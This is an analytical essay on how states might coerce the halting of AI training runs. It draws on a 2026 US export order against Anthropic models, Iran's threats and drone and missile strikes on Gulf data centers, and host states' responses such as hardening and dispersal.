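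The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, imposed an export control that required a license for any export or transfer of the models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported.

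Lutnick's order met some of Schelling's conditions better than others. Anthropic knew what it had to do and could do it immediately, but it could not tell what would satisfy the government because the letter didn't say what was wrong. Settling that took more than two weeks. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke the agreement, which gave him what Schelling would call a repeatable threat.

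The government also needed little formal process to issue the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order had not gone through review by other agencies and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent companies private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

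The legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests it may have lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The administration has since gained another means of control, a framework for new frontier models. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

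The June order applied to models Anthropic had already trained, not to a training run. But the same legal theory might reach a run in Abu Dhabi, because the developer would have to send the partly trained model abroad, and Washington also controls the supply of chips there. So in Delaney's third step, the American government's chance of making one company stop looks fairly high. The episode may also strengthen his first step. If Washington can switch off a company's best models in an evening, Beijing has less reason to think the company could keep a superintelligence from Washington.

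Lutnick was not acting under a foreign threat, so June 2026 shows what the American government can do to a company but gives little evidence of whether it would do so to satisfy China. Giving in to a public ultimatum would be humiliating. Delaney suggests that Washington could avoid this by slowing down but attributing the decision to its own worries about safety. A confidential letter to one company that gave no reasons would suit that purpose well.

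### A Chinese tenant in Malaysia

The United States could also make such a threat. Suppose Washington concludes that a Chinese company is training a dangerous model in Malaysia, and threatens to bomb the cluster unless the run stops by the end of the month. Several companies could be involved, as in ByteDance's plan to use a Malaysian cluster through Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would own and operate the cluster and that a server maker called Aivres would supply it. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, but Aolani had only about $100 million worth at the time, and it was unclear who was paying for the rest.

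Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance wanted the chips for research and to serve customers outside China. Nvidia said the arrangement in Malaysia was legal.

Washington would first have to choose whether to address its threat to Beijing or Kuala Lumpur. President Kennedy faced a similar choice in October 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Schelling notes that Kennedy aimed his televised speech directly at the Soviet Union, which owned the missiles, and expressed concern for the Cubans, who hosted them. Moscow answered as though the quarrel were between the United States and Cuba, accusing Washington of dictating Cuban policy. Schelling reads this as an attempt to avoid a commitment to fight.

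Beijing could likewise call the threat American bullying of Malaysia, and so avoid both defending ByteDance's cluster and ordering ByteDance to stop. If it wanted to comply, it could probably make the company obey. But it would have good reason to fear Schelling's second mile, and might reasonably take a demand to stop one training run as a step toward stopping them all. Washington already kept the best chips out of China, and in November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new rules put Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese customers at risk.

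The Malaysian government controls the territory but may know little about what the data centers there are computing. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12 that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. Without such a law, officials who received an American ultimatum might have to ask the operators what was running. Malaysia is a much stronger state than Lebanon was in 2006, but a state that hosts AI computing also has to know who is using the chips and for what, a kind of capacity that Pearlman and Atzili's cases hardly involved.

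Malaysia has nevertheless responded quickly to American pressure that involved no force. On November 18 Johari said that the country's data centers should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry also asked Washington to clarify the restrictions and planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once it had an official statement of the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). This illustrates Schelling's first condition, because the host was willing to act but needed to know exactly what the demand was.

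A more specific demand got a faster answer. On November 23 the United States blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia that it suspected of diverting chips. The next day Malaysia said it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve them (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). One of the seven, Speedmatrix, belongs to the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). A threat against that cluster would have involved companies from three countries before it reached the Chinese government.

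Malaysia had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Data centers have brought it nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)), and they need American chips. In mid-November, bankers said that about half the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled (Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026)). Schelling describes a similar tactic from June 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and warned their allies not to try to dislodge them. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Schelling argues that this kind of pressure gives the other side no sudden act of violence to respond to.

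Threatening either company would work no better than threatening the Malaysian government. Aolani would lose machines worth many times everything else it owned, so it would have strong reason to switch them off, but it has no control over what ByteDance does afterward. ByteDance could end the run itself but would lose no hardware if it refused. The missiles would land among Malaysian workers, in a country that was helping the United States catch chip smugglers. If Malaysia expelled ByteDance, the United States might soon have to make the same threat to Indonesia, where ByteDance was already considering a cluster of more than 7,000 Nvidia chips.

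## What happened when Iran threatened and struck data centers in the Gulf?

The threats against clusters in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia are hypothetical, but in 2026 Iran threatened American companies' data centers in the Gulf and attacked some of them. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel and wanted them to stop bombing the country and killing its people.

### The March 1 strikes

The war began on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets, hit two data centers in the Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

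Amazon said a nearby drone strike had damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The building was probably not hit directly. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a London defense think tank, attributes the damage to debris. The analysis considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati sites, since the drones were accurate enough to hit a building that large.

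AWS divides its Emirati operation into three "availability zones", which are supposed to fail independently so that customers can keep working if one goes down. The drones knocked out two of the three zones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time.

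*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software went down across the region. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Some Gulf governments couldn't, because their laws required them to keep sensitive data inside the country, according to *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026).

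Repairs took far longer than the first outages. Amazon's damaged sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. Tangermann (2026) reported that week in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers had permanently lost data.

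After the attack, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Read literally, this means that Iran attacked to find out what the centers did. That may be a translation error, since The Intercept understood Iranian state television to mean that the attack was supposed to highlight their role. Iran is not known to have made any demand of Amazon or the Emirates before March 1, so apparently neither had a chance to prevent the attack by complying.

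### The list of 29 sites

On March 11 a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force behind the attacks on Amazon. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike disrupted military pay. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Shopifreaks' *Iranian State Media Names Google, Microsoft, Palantir, and Others as Potential Targets* (2026) reports that Iran blamed Israel for an attack on a Tehran bank. A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), said that the United States had attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes.

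The same day, Tasnim, a news agency tied to the IRGC, published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. By CSIS's count, six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Tasnim wrote that as the war expanded, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets gradually widens", according to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026).

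Many of the sites on Tasnim's list were offices. Desmarais (2026), in *'Enemy technology infrastructure'*, reports that the list included Palantir's main offices and Nvidia's engineering center in Tel Aviv. Tasnim chose most locations because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services for the region. It listed four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google, at least one of them in Abu Dhabi, for allegedly providing infrastructure to "military entities". The list included no conditions or deadline, so the companies could not tell from it how to be removed.

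### An ultimatum and a strike on Bahrain

On March 31, the IRGC made assassinations a condition of its threat. In a statement to the American government, it named 18 companies and said they "must expect the destruction of their related units" for every assassination in Iran, as quoted in Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026). The threat would take effect at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. The IRGC justified it by claiming that American technology companies were the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets. It told the companies' employees to leave work at once and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

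bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* gives all 18 names. They include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, and also companies less involved in cloud computing, such as Boeing, Tesla and JPMorgan. G42, the Emirati landlord of the Abu Dhabi campus, is on the list. Amazon isn't.

An Iranian strike hit Amazon's facility in Bahrain on April 1, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. On April 2 the IRGC said it had "attacked and destroyed" the center in an operation against seven sites linked to the United States and Israel. It presented the attack as carrying out its warning, because the assassinations had continued. It threatened to punish the companies it had already named "much more severely" if there were more assassinations, as quoted in Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center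 in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

There is good evidence that an attack took place, but less evidence that it destroyed the center. *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat* reports that Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack that Wednesday. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. CNN dates the first attack on the center to April 30, but this is probably a mistake for April 1, because a truce had been in force for three weeks by April 30.

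Iran also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Dubai's media office denied it the same day, and The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) treats the matter as unresolved.

### The video of Stargate UAE

On April 3, Iran threatened the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, spokesman for Iran's Khatam al-Anbiya military headquarters, warned that if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants, Iran would attack Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, as well as "all similar companies within the region that have American shareholders". He promised them "complete and utter annihilation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*.

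The video then zoomed in on what looked like empty desert near Abu Dhabi, switched to a night-vision view of the Stargate site, and displayed the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

Zolfaghari's reference to shareholders makes this threat unusually broad. Taken literally, it covers a company that Emiratis run and mostly own if Americans hold some of its shares. The site was still under construction, so an attack would have delayed the project without interrupting any training.

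Iran had not attacked the campus by April 6, and a truce brokered by Pakistan began on April 8. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued the next day that the site remained a potential target despite the truce.

### The July attacks

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July after attacks on ships near the Strait of Hormuz. By July 11, American forces had completed three rounds of strikes on Iran in a week, and the latest round hit about 140 targets, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026).

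On July 21, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It called the attack retaliation for American strikes the day before at Darkhoveyn, where Iran was building a nuclear power plant, according to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). It also gave a second reason, according to CNN, which reported that a post on Telegram described Amazon as a cloud provider for American military intelligence. Three days later, Iran claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait*.

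Satellite images support the claim that Iran hit the data centers. The IRGC released detailed pictures of damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg checked them against less sharp, independent images from the European Space Agency, which also showed damage, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The damage alone doesn't prove that Iran destroyed either facility.

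ICTbusiness notes that Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications operator, runs the Askar facility, which hosts AWS equipment. So what Iran described as an attack on Amazon also hit a site run by a Bahraini company.

The July strikes seem to have had no new effect on Amazon's services. The company's Bahrain region had been unavailable since the spring, and Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

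### New threats in October and November

In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region could be attacked, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state television channel PressTV, describes the threat as conditional on further American aggression.

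Rezaei was blunter in an interview with CNN at the end of November. He said that if the White House ordered new strikes, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centers (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He specifically threatened data centers that American companies were still building for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* reported that he also said Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region.

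### Who could have complied?

Iran attached conditions to most of its threats after March 11, including the one against the 18 named companies. The conditions all concerned what governments did.

| Date | Speaker | Addressee | Demand | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Tasnim | No specific addressee | None | None | The March 31 ultimatum; later strikes on Amazon in Bahrain |
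| March 31 | IRGC | American government | End assassinations in Iran | 8 p.m. Tehran time, April 1 | A strike on Amazon in Bahrain; the IRGC said assassinations had continued |
| April 2 | IRGC | United States and Israel | End assassinations | None | Truce on April 8 |
| April 3 | Zolfaghari | United States | Do not attack Iranian power plants | None | Truce on April 8; no reported attack on the campus |
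| October | Rezaei | United States | No further attacks on Iran | None | He repeated the threat in November |
| November 30 | Rezaei | United States | No new attacks on Iran | None | Outcome still open in early December |

The March 31 demand meets part of Schelling's standard for compellence. Iran specified what had to stop and when the penalty would begin, and the United States and Israel could in principle have complied. But Microsoft couldn't have stopped an assassination in Tehran by switching off its servers in Dubai. Iran asked the companies' employees only to go home and stay away.

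In the Abu Dhabi example, the cluster is threatened because of the work done there. Iran used data centers more as hostages, to influence decisions made in Washington and Jerusalem. This fits Harkavy's account of how weaker powers put pressure on strong, distant ones.

### Why did Iran choose data centers?

Iran officially said it targeted the data centers because the American military used them. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. RUSI notes that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also hosts Maven, the American military's targeting system. According to Kahn, several news organizations reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

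None of this shows that the buildings Iran hit were used for military work. AWS has data centers around the world, and American rules generally require contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on military premises, though an official can authorize exceptions. Just Security said it knew of no public report that the United States had used data centers in the Gulf for storage or AI processing. Responsible Statecraft asserts that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data, but it doesn't show that both jobs ran in the same place.

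RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings contained military workloads. Military workloads are an even weaker explanation for July, when the Bahrain region had already been out of service for months. The Pentagon's use of AWS may still have been why Iran considered Amazon an enemy, but it doesn't explain how destroying these particular machines would have weakened American forces.

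RUSI also suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs. The Gulf states had spent years building a reputation as safe places to invest, and American technology companies drive much of the growth in the American stock market. Iran's other attacks, on its neighbors' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, support this explanation. So does Responsible Statecraft's report that Iran left Chinese data centers in the Gulf alone. If Iran had only wanted to frighten investors away from the Emirates, striking a Chinese site might have worked nearly as well, but it would have angered a government Iran needed.

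Rezaei openly described an economic aim in November, which is good evidence of what Iran hoped to achieve by then, but not of what its commanders were thinking on March 1. They may have developed the strategy only after seeing how much alarm the first attacks caused. The Straits Times reported that the attacks led Emirati officials to revise their plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, but that doesn't prove Iran attacked for that reason.

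The attack on Bank Sepah came ten days after the first strikes, so it can't explain them, but it could explain why Tasnim published its list on March 11. Shopifreaks reports that Iran cited the bank attack as its reason for adding economic and banking targets across the region, and Tasnim wrote of an "infrastructure war". Retaliation in a broader sense fits the whole sequence better, since Iran tied its attacks to the start of the war, then to assassinations, and then to Darkhoveyn.

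Data centers were also easy targets. They are large and can't move, and much of their cooling and backup power equipment is outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said destroying some of the chillers can take an entire data center offline. Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted by CNN, called data centers giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and said owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. But the Gulf has many large, fragile buildings, so vulnerability doesn't explain why Iran kept targeting Amazon.

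Several of these explanations can be true at once. American ownership is the most consistent feature of the targets Iran chose outside Israel, and economic pressure explains that choice better than military use does. Retaliation explains much of the timing. Analysts don't know who made the decision. RUSI says a junior commander may have chosen the March 1 targets without orders from the remaining leadership, in which case looking for a national strategy behind them could be partly misguided.

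### What would carry over to a training run?

The Iranian attacks show that a state will strike privately owned computing in a third country during a war. They are much weaker evidence about what a state would do in peacetime. The United States and Israel had already killed Iran's leader and were bombing the country, so attacking Amazon's data centers added relatively little to the retaliation Iran could expect. A rival that bombed a training cluster in Abu Dhabi in peacetime might start a war with both the Emirates and the United States.

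The case also offers little evidence that such threats change anyone's behavior. The March 31 ultimatum apparently failed, since the IRGC said the assassinations had continued. Washington may have held back from striking Iranian power plants in April partly to protect Stargate, but Iran was also threatening energy infrastructure and a truce was days away, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the threat to Stargate.

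July was a better test of whether Iran would carry out its threats. Zolfaghari had threatened annihilation if the United States attacked power plants, and on July 20 the United States struck an unfinished nuclear power plant. Iran responded by attacking an Amazon cloud region that was already out of service. Zolfaghari's threat may have lapsed with the truce, or may not have covered a plant still under construction. But the response was far smaller than the one he had described, and companies would have reason to consider that when deciding how seriously to take the next threat.

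The physical damage is more relevant to a training run. A small number of drones disabled data centers for more than six months, and a training cluster depends on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment. A government trying to stop a frontier model would want a delay of roughly that length. But AWS had to make repairs during a war, and a developer that could move its run elsewhere might lose much less time.

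Rezaei's November threat is closer to the hypothetical one, because he made it during a lull in the fighting and directed it at AI data centers that were still under construction. American companies could remove some of Iran's targets by abandoning those projects, but they couldn't meet Rezaei's demand that the White House not attack Iran again.

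## How do host states react?

Shutting down data centers wouldn't have satisfied Iran, which wanted the United States and Israel to stop attacking it, so the Gulf states could only try to protect the sites and themselves. A state that hosts a threatened training run could also end the run.

### The host's choices

A host under threat has six main choices, and it can combine them. The drawbacks and conditions in this table are inferences, since no host is known to have faced a military threat over a training run.

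| Choice | Main cost to the host | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Shut or limit the project | Lost business and investment; a reputation for giving in | The project is worth little to the host, and the threatener wants nothing else |
| Inspect it | Tenants who won't share their secrets may leave | The threatener has misjudged the work and would believe the inspectors |
| Bargain with the threatener | Concessions; distrust from the tenant's home state | The host has something else the threatener wants |
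| Harden and disperse the sites | Money, delay and duplicated equipment | The host expects repeated attacks with weapons it can mostly stop |
| Seek protection | Dependence on an ally and exposure to its wars | The ally values the site enough to defend it |
| Retaliate | Further attacks | The host can hit something the attacker values without starting a bigger war |

The Emirates would lose much more than rent by shutting down an American company's cluster. The US government decides whether G42 can keep buying Nvidia chips, and it would presumably object if G42 expelled an American tenant because a rival of the United States demanded it. Giving in could also invite further threats against other tenants or buildings. A country that rents a few hundred servers to a foreign startup has much less to lose.

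The Emirates might lose less revenue by limiting the project. They could let companies run finished models on the campus but ban training runs above a certain size. The campus may mostly run models for customers anyway, so it could keep most of its business. The threatening state would still need a way to verify the ban, and the developer could train the model in Texas instead.

Inspections could provide that check, but the Emirates would not be a credible inspector. Sheikh Tahnoun controls the landlord and chairs a fund that owns part of OpenAI, so a rival would have good reason to doubt Emirati inspectors who reported that OpenAI was training nothing dangerous. Inspectors from the rival's own government would be more convincing, but OpenAI and Washington would be much less willing to let them in.

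### How the Emirates are changing the campus

The Emirates have mainly chosen to harden their data centers and spread them out. Officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after Iran first fired on the Gulf, according to the September Reuters report in The Straits Times, which relied on six unnamed people familiar with the matter. Four of the six said the five-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus.

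Two people confirmed to Reuters that the original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war. Air defenses that protect the base might also help the data center, but the location puts the center close to an existing Iranian target.

The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster, is still expected to go ahead, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Three of the sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling systems. Officials are also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and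 Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders there would have less warning of an attack.

Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that parts of Dubai's planned new airport may also go underground. This suggests that the UAE government is preparing for Iranian missiles in general, not only protecting AI.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was going as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. That is compatible with the unnamed sources' account, because builders can finish the first phase while officials redesign the rest. Reuters couldn't determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and the schedule.

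Construction has continued since then. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase was due to start operating before the end of the year. By early December, the first two buildings were finished and Khazna was preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper.

Khazna was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, according to Nagraj. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for a campus in Al Ain. Neither site is known to be part of the redesign. Khazna probably planned the Ajman site before the war, since it was nearly ready by December.

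### What hardening and dispersal can achieve

Dispersal protects AI services for customers better than it protects frontier training. Several sites can serve customers about as well as one, and if an attacker destroys one, the others can take over some of its work. A frontier training run is harder to divide because its chips constantly exchange data. Developers can link distant sites, but an attacker could then interrupt the run by hitting one site or cutting the cables between them. If the later phases become a string of 200-megawatt data centers, none could host a one-gigawatt run by itself. The redesign might therefore limit frontier training in the Emirates, though nobody has presented it that way.

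Air defense is the other main part of the plan. According to the Middle East Institute, a government can put interceptors around each large data center or rely on the national system that also protects cities and bases. The institute expects the national approach to cost more, because a whole country is usually harder to defend than a few sites.

By the institute's figures, Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war up to May 6. About 7 percent of the missiles and 5 percent of the drones got through. The institute concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present." That may be too optimistic, since a few drones put Amazon's sites out of action for months. If 5 percent get through, an attacker that sends 60 drones at one data center can expect three hits. Interceptors next to the building might do better than average, but China, which is more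 likely than Iran to make the threat in the Abu Dhabi example, has more advanced missiles.

Concrete and interceptors also don't protect against the lower steps of the MAIM ladder, such as espionage and cyberattack. Less than two months after the March strikes, the think tank TRENDS published *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (Al Neyadi, 2026), which concentrates on these dangers. It lists stolen models, corrupted training data and malicious software hidden in equipment. Al Neyadi also points out that a small fault in the cooling or power systems can make a data center shut itself down, so a hacker could stop a training run without damaging the chips. Each additional site would give hackers more cooling and power systems to attack.

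The Emirates have also temporarily let banks move some data to foreign data centers. The central bank gave permission in March, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Emirati rules usually require banks to keep customer data in the country. Moving data was much faster than building bunkers, but a host that relies on it for long loses some of the business it built the data centers to attract.

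### Emirati retaliation

The UAE publicly presented itself as a bystander with a right to self-defense. In *UAE Condemns in Strongest Terms Iran's Blatant Missile Attacks* (2026), issued on the first day of the war, the foreign ministry called the attacks a "flagrant violation of national sovereignty." On March 3, in *UAE Retains Its Right to Self-Defense* (2026), it said that the country was not a party to the war and had not let anyone use its territory to attack Iran. The ministry also claimed that Emirati forces had intercepted every one of more than a thousand attacks, which can't be right because drones had hit Amazon's data centers two days earlier.

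The same day, Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026) reported that the government was considering joining the fighting. It apparently did, attacking Iran both before and after the April truce, according to unnamed sources in Energy Connects' *UAE Is Said to Have Hit Iran Earlier in War*. JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, lists an oil refinery, a petrochemical complex and the port city of Bandar Abbas among the targets.

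These reports link some of the strikes to Iranian attacks on Emirati oil, gas and petrochemical plants, but neither links any to the attacks on Amazon. Emirati leaders may have been less willing to fight over an American company's data centers than over the industries that fund their state, although the unnamed sources may just not have mentioned Amazon.

*Retaliating Without Becoming an Open Belligerent* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, argues that Abu Dhabi limited its retaliation against Iran because it wanted to avoid a wider war and put protecting its people, infrastructure and economy ahead of punishing Iran. A country that presents itself as a safe place to invest would lose a lot by becoming an open combatant.

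It is hard to tell whether retaliation protected the data centers. All of Iran's confirmed hits on data centers after March 1 were in Bahrain, which is consistent with deterrence. But Bahrain, a small country that hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, was an easier choice for Iran. Retaliation also didn't stop attacks on the Emirates altogether, since its foreign ministry later condemned new missile and drone attacks in *UAE Strongly Condemns Renewed Unprovoked Iranian Aggression Using Missiles and Drones*.

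### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain

Saudi Arabia has explored bargaining. In May the Financial Times reported that Riyadh had discussed a non-aggression pact between Iran and its neighbors, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia floats Middle Eastern non-aggression pact with Iran* (2026). The pact would be modeled on the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which eased Cold War tensions. European governments supported the idea, as The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia pushes for regional non-aggression pact with Iran* (2026) also reported, but the Saudi government hadn't confirmed it. Such a pact would protect data centers along with everything else in the country, and neither report suggests that Riyadh offered to limit its AI projects.

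Saudi Arabia has kept building data centres. By September, Humain and its partner DataVolt had started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is on the Red Sea coast, on the opposite side of the country from Iran, though there is no evidence that the war determined the location.

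ThePrint describes the Emirates as relying more heavily on the United States and Israel for security while Saudi Arabia looks at other arrangements. The disagreement between the two Gulf states became public in the spring, when the Emirates left the oil producers' group OPEC.

Qatar suspended most of its natural gas production in early March because of Iranian attacks, Axios reported. It kept its main AI deal, a $20 billion joint venture between the state-backed company Qai and the investment firm Brookfield. This is weak evidence of how Qatar would treat a working computing cluster, because gas plants under attack can explode, while continuing a joint venture that is still mostly a plan endangers no one.

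Bahrain has suffered the most attacks on data centers and has had the least opportunity to redesign them. Amazon opened its cloud region there in 2019, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Bahrain's data centers were therefore already operating, while its neighbors' biggest AI projects were still under construction. After the April strike, Bahraini authorities said only that they were taking measures at the site, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The government isn't known to have announced any change to its AI plans.

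Iran was still attacking Bahrain on November 21, when it hit an industrial facility. Attacks that day injured two people, according to Al-Monitor's *Bahrain says Iran strikes industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had aimed at American military positions. Even if Bahrain expelled Amazon, Iran would still have a reason to attack the country because it hosts the US Fifth Fleet.

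### Did Washington draw the hosts in?

Responsible Statecraft argues that American policy turned the Gulf's data centers into targets. To get American chips, G42 and Humain had to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and give up their Chinese technology investments. Washington then went to war with Iran without consulting the Gulf governments, which had lobbied against it, and reportedly left them out of the talks on the April truce. On this view, the hosts took on the risks of a military strategy they never agreed to. Responsible Statecraft recommends that Washington consult a partner before using commercial computing on the partner's territory for military targeting.

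The complaint about consultation is strong. The claim about the data centers is weaker, because no public evidence shows that those in the Gulf processed targeting data. The hosts also wanted the deal that came with those conditions, and at least one still does. In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said, "The UAE is all in on American tech, we are not hedging."

In *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Atalan expects the host states to carry on with their AI plans, but with delays and diversification. Atalan wants Gulf governments to treat AI campuses like ports and energy terminals, with national security standards and emergency plans, and to back one another up, so that data centers in Saudi Arabia or Qatar could take over if those in the Emirates failed.

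The Middle East Institute argues that threats often lead states to invest more in a technology. Its examples include South Korea, which began a state-led industrial drive after the United States announced a partial troop withdrawal in 1969, and Taiwan, which built its chip industry under threat of invasion. But both countries were investing to survive, whereas the United Arab Emirates took up AI to depend less on oil and could choose another industry if AI became too dangerous.

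The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have kept building since the spring, which supports Atalan's prediction. Regional backup looks less promising, because the two biggest hosts are on worse terms than before the war and the backup sites would be within range of the same weapons. Iran attacked Saudi Arabia and Qatar as well. Atalan also suggests backup capacity in places such as the United States, India and Singapore, which would be safer but would take work away from the Gulf.

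The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Responsible Statecraft explains how the hosts became targets and Atalan predicts how they will respond. A host government can resent Washington for starting a war without consulting it and still want to buy Nvidia's chips.

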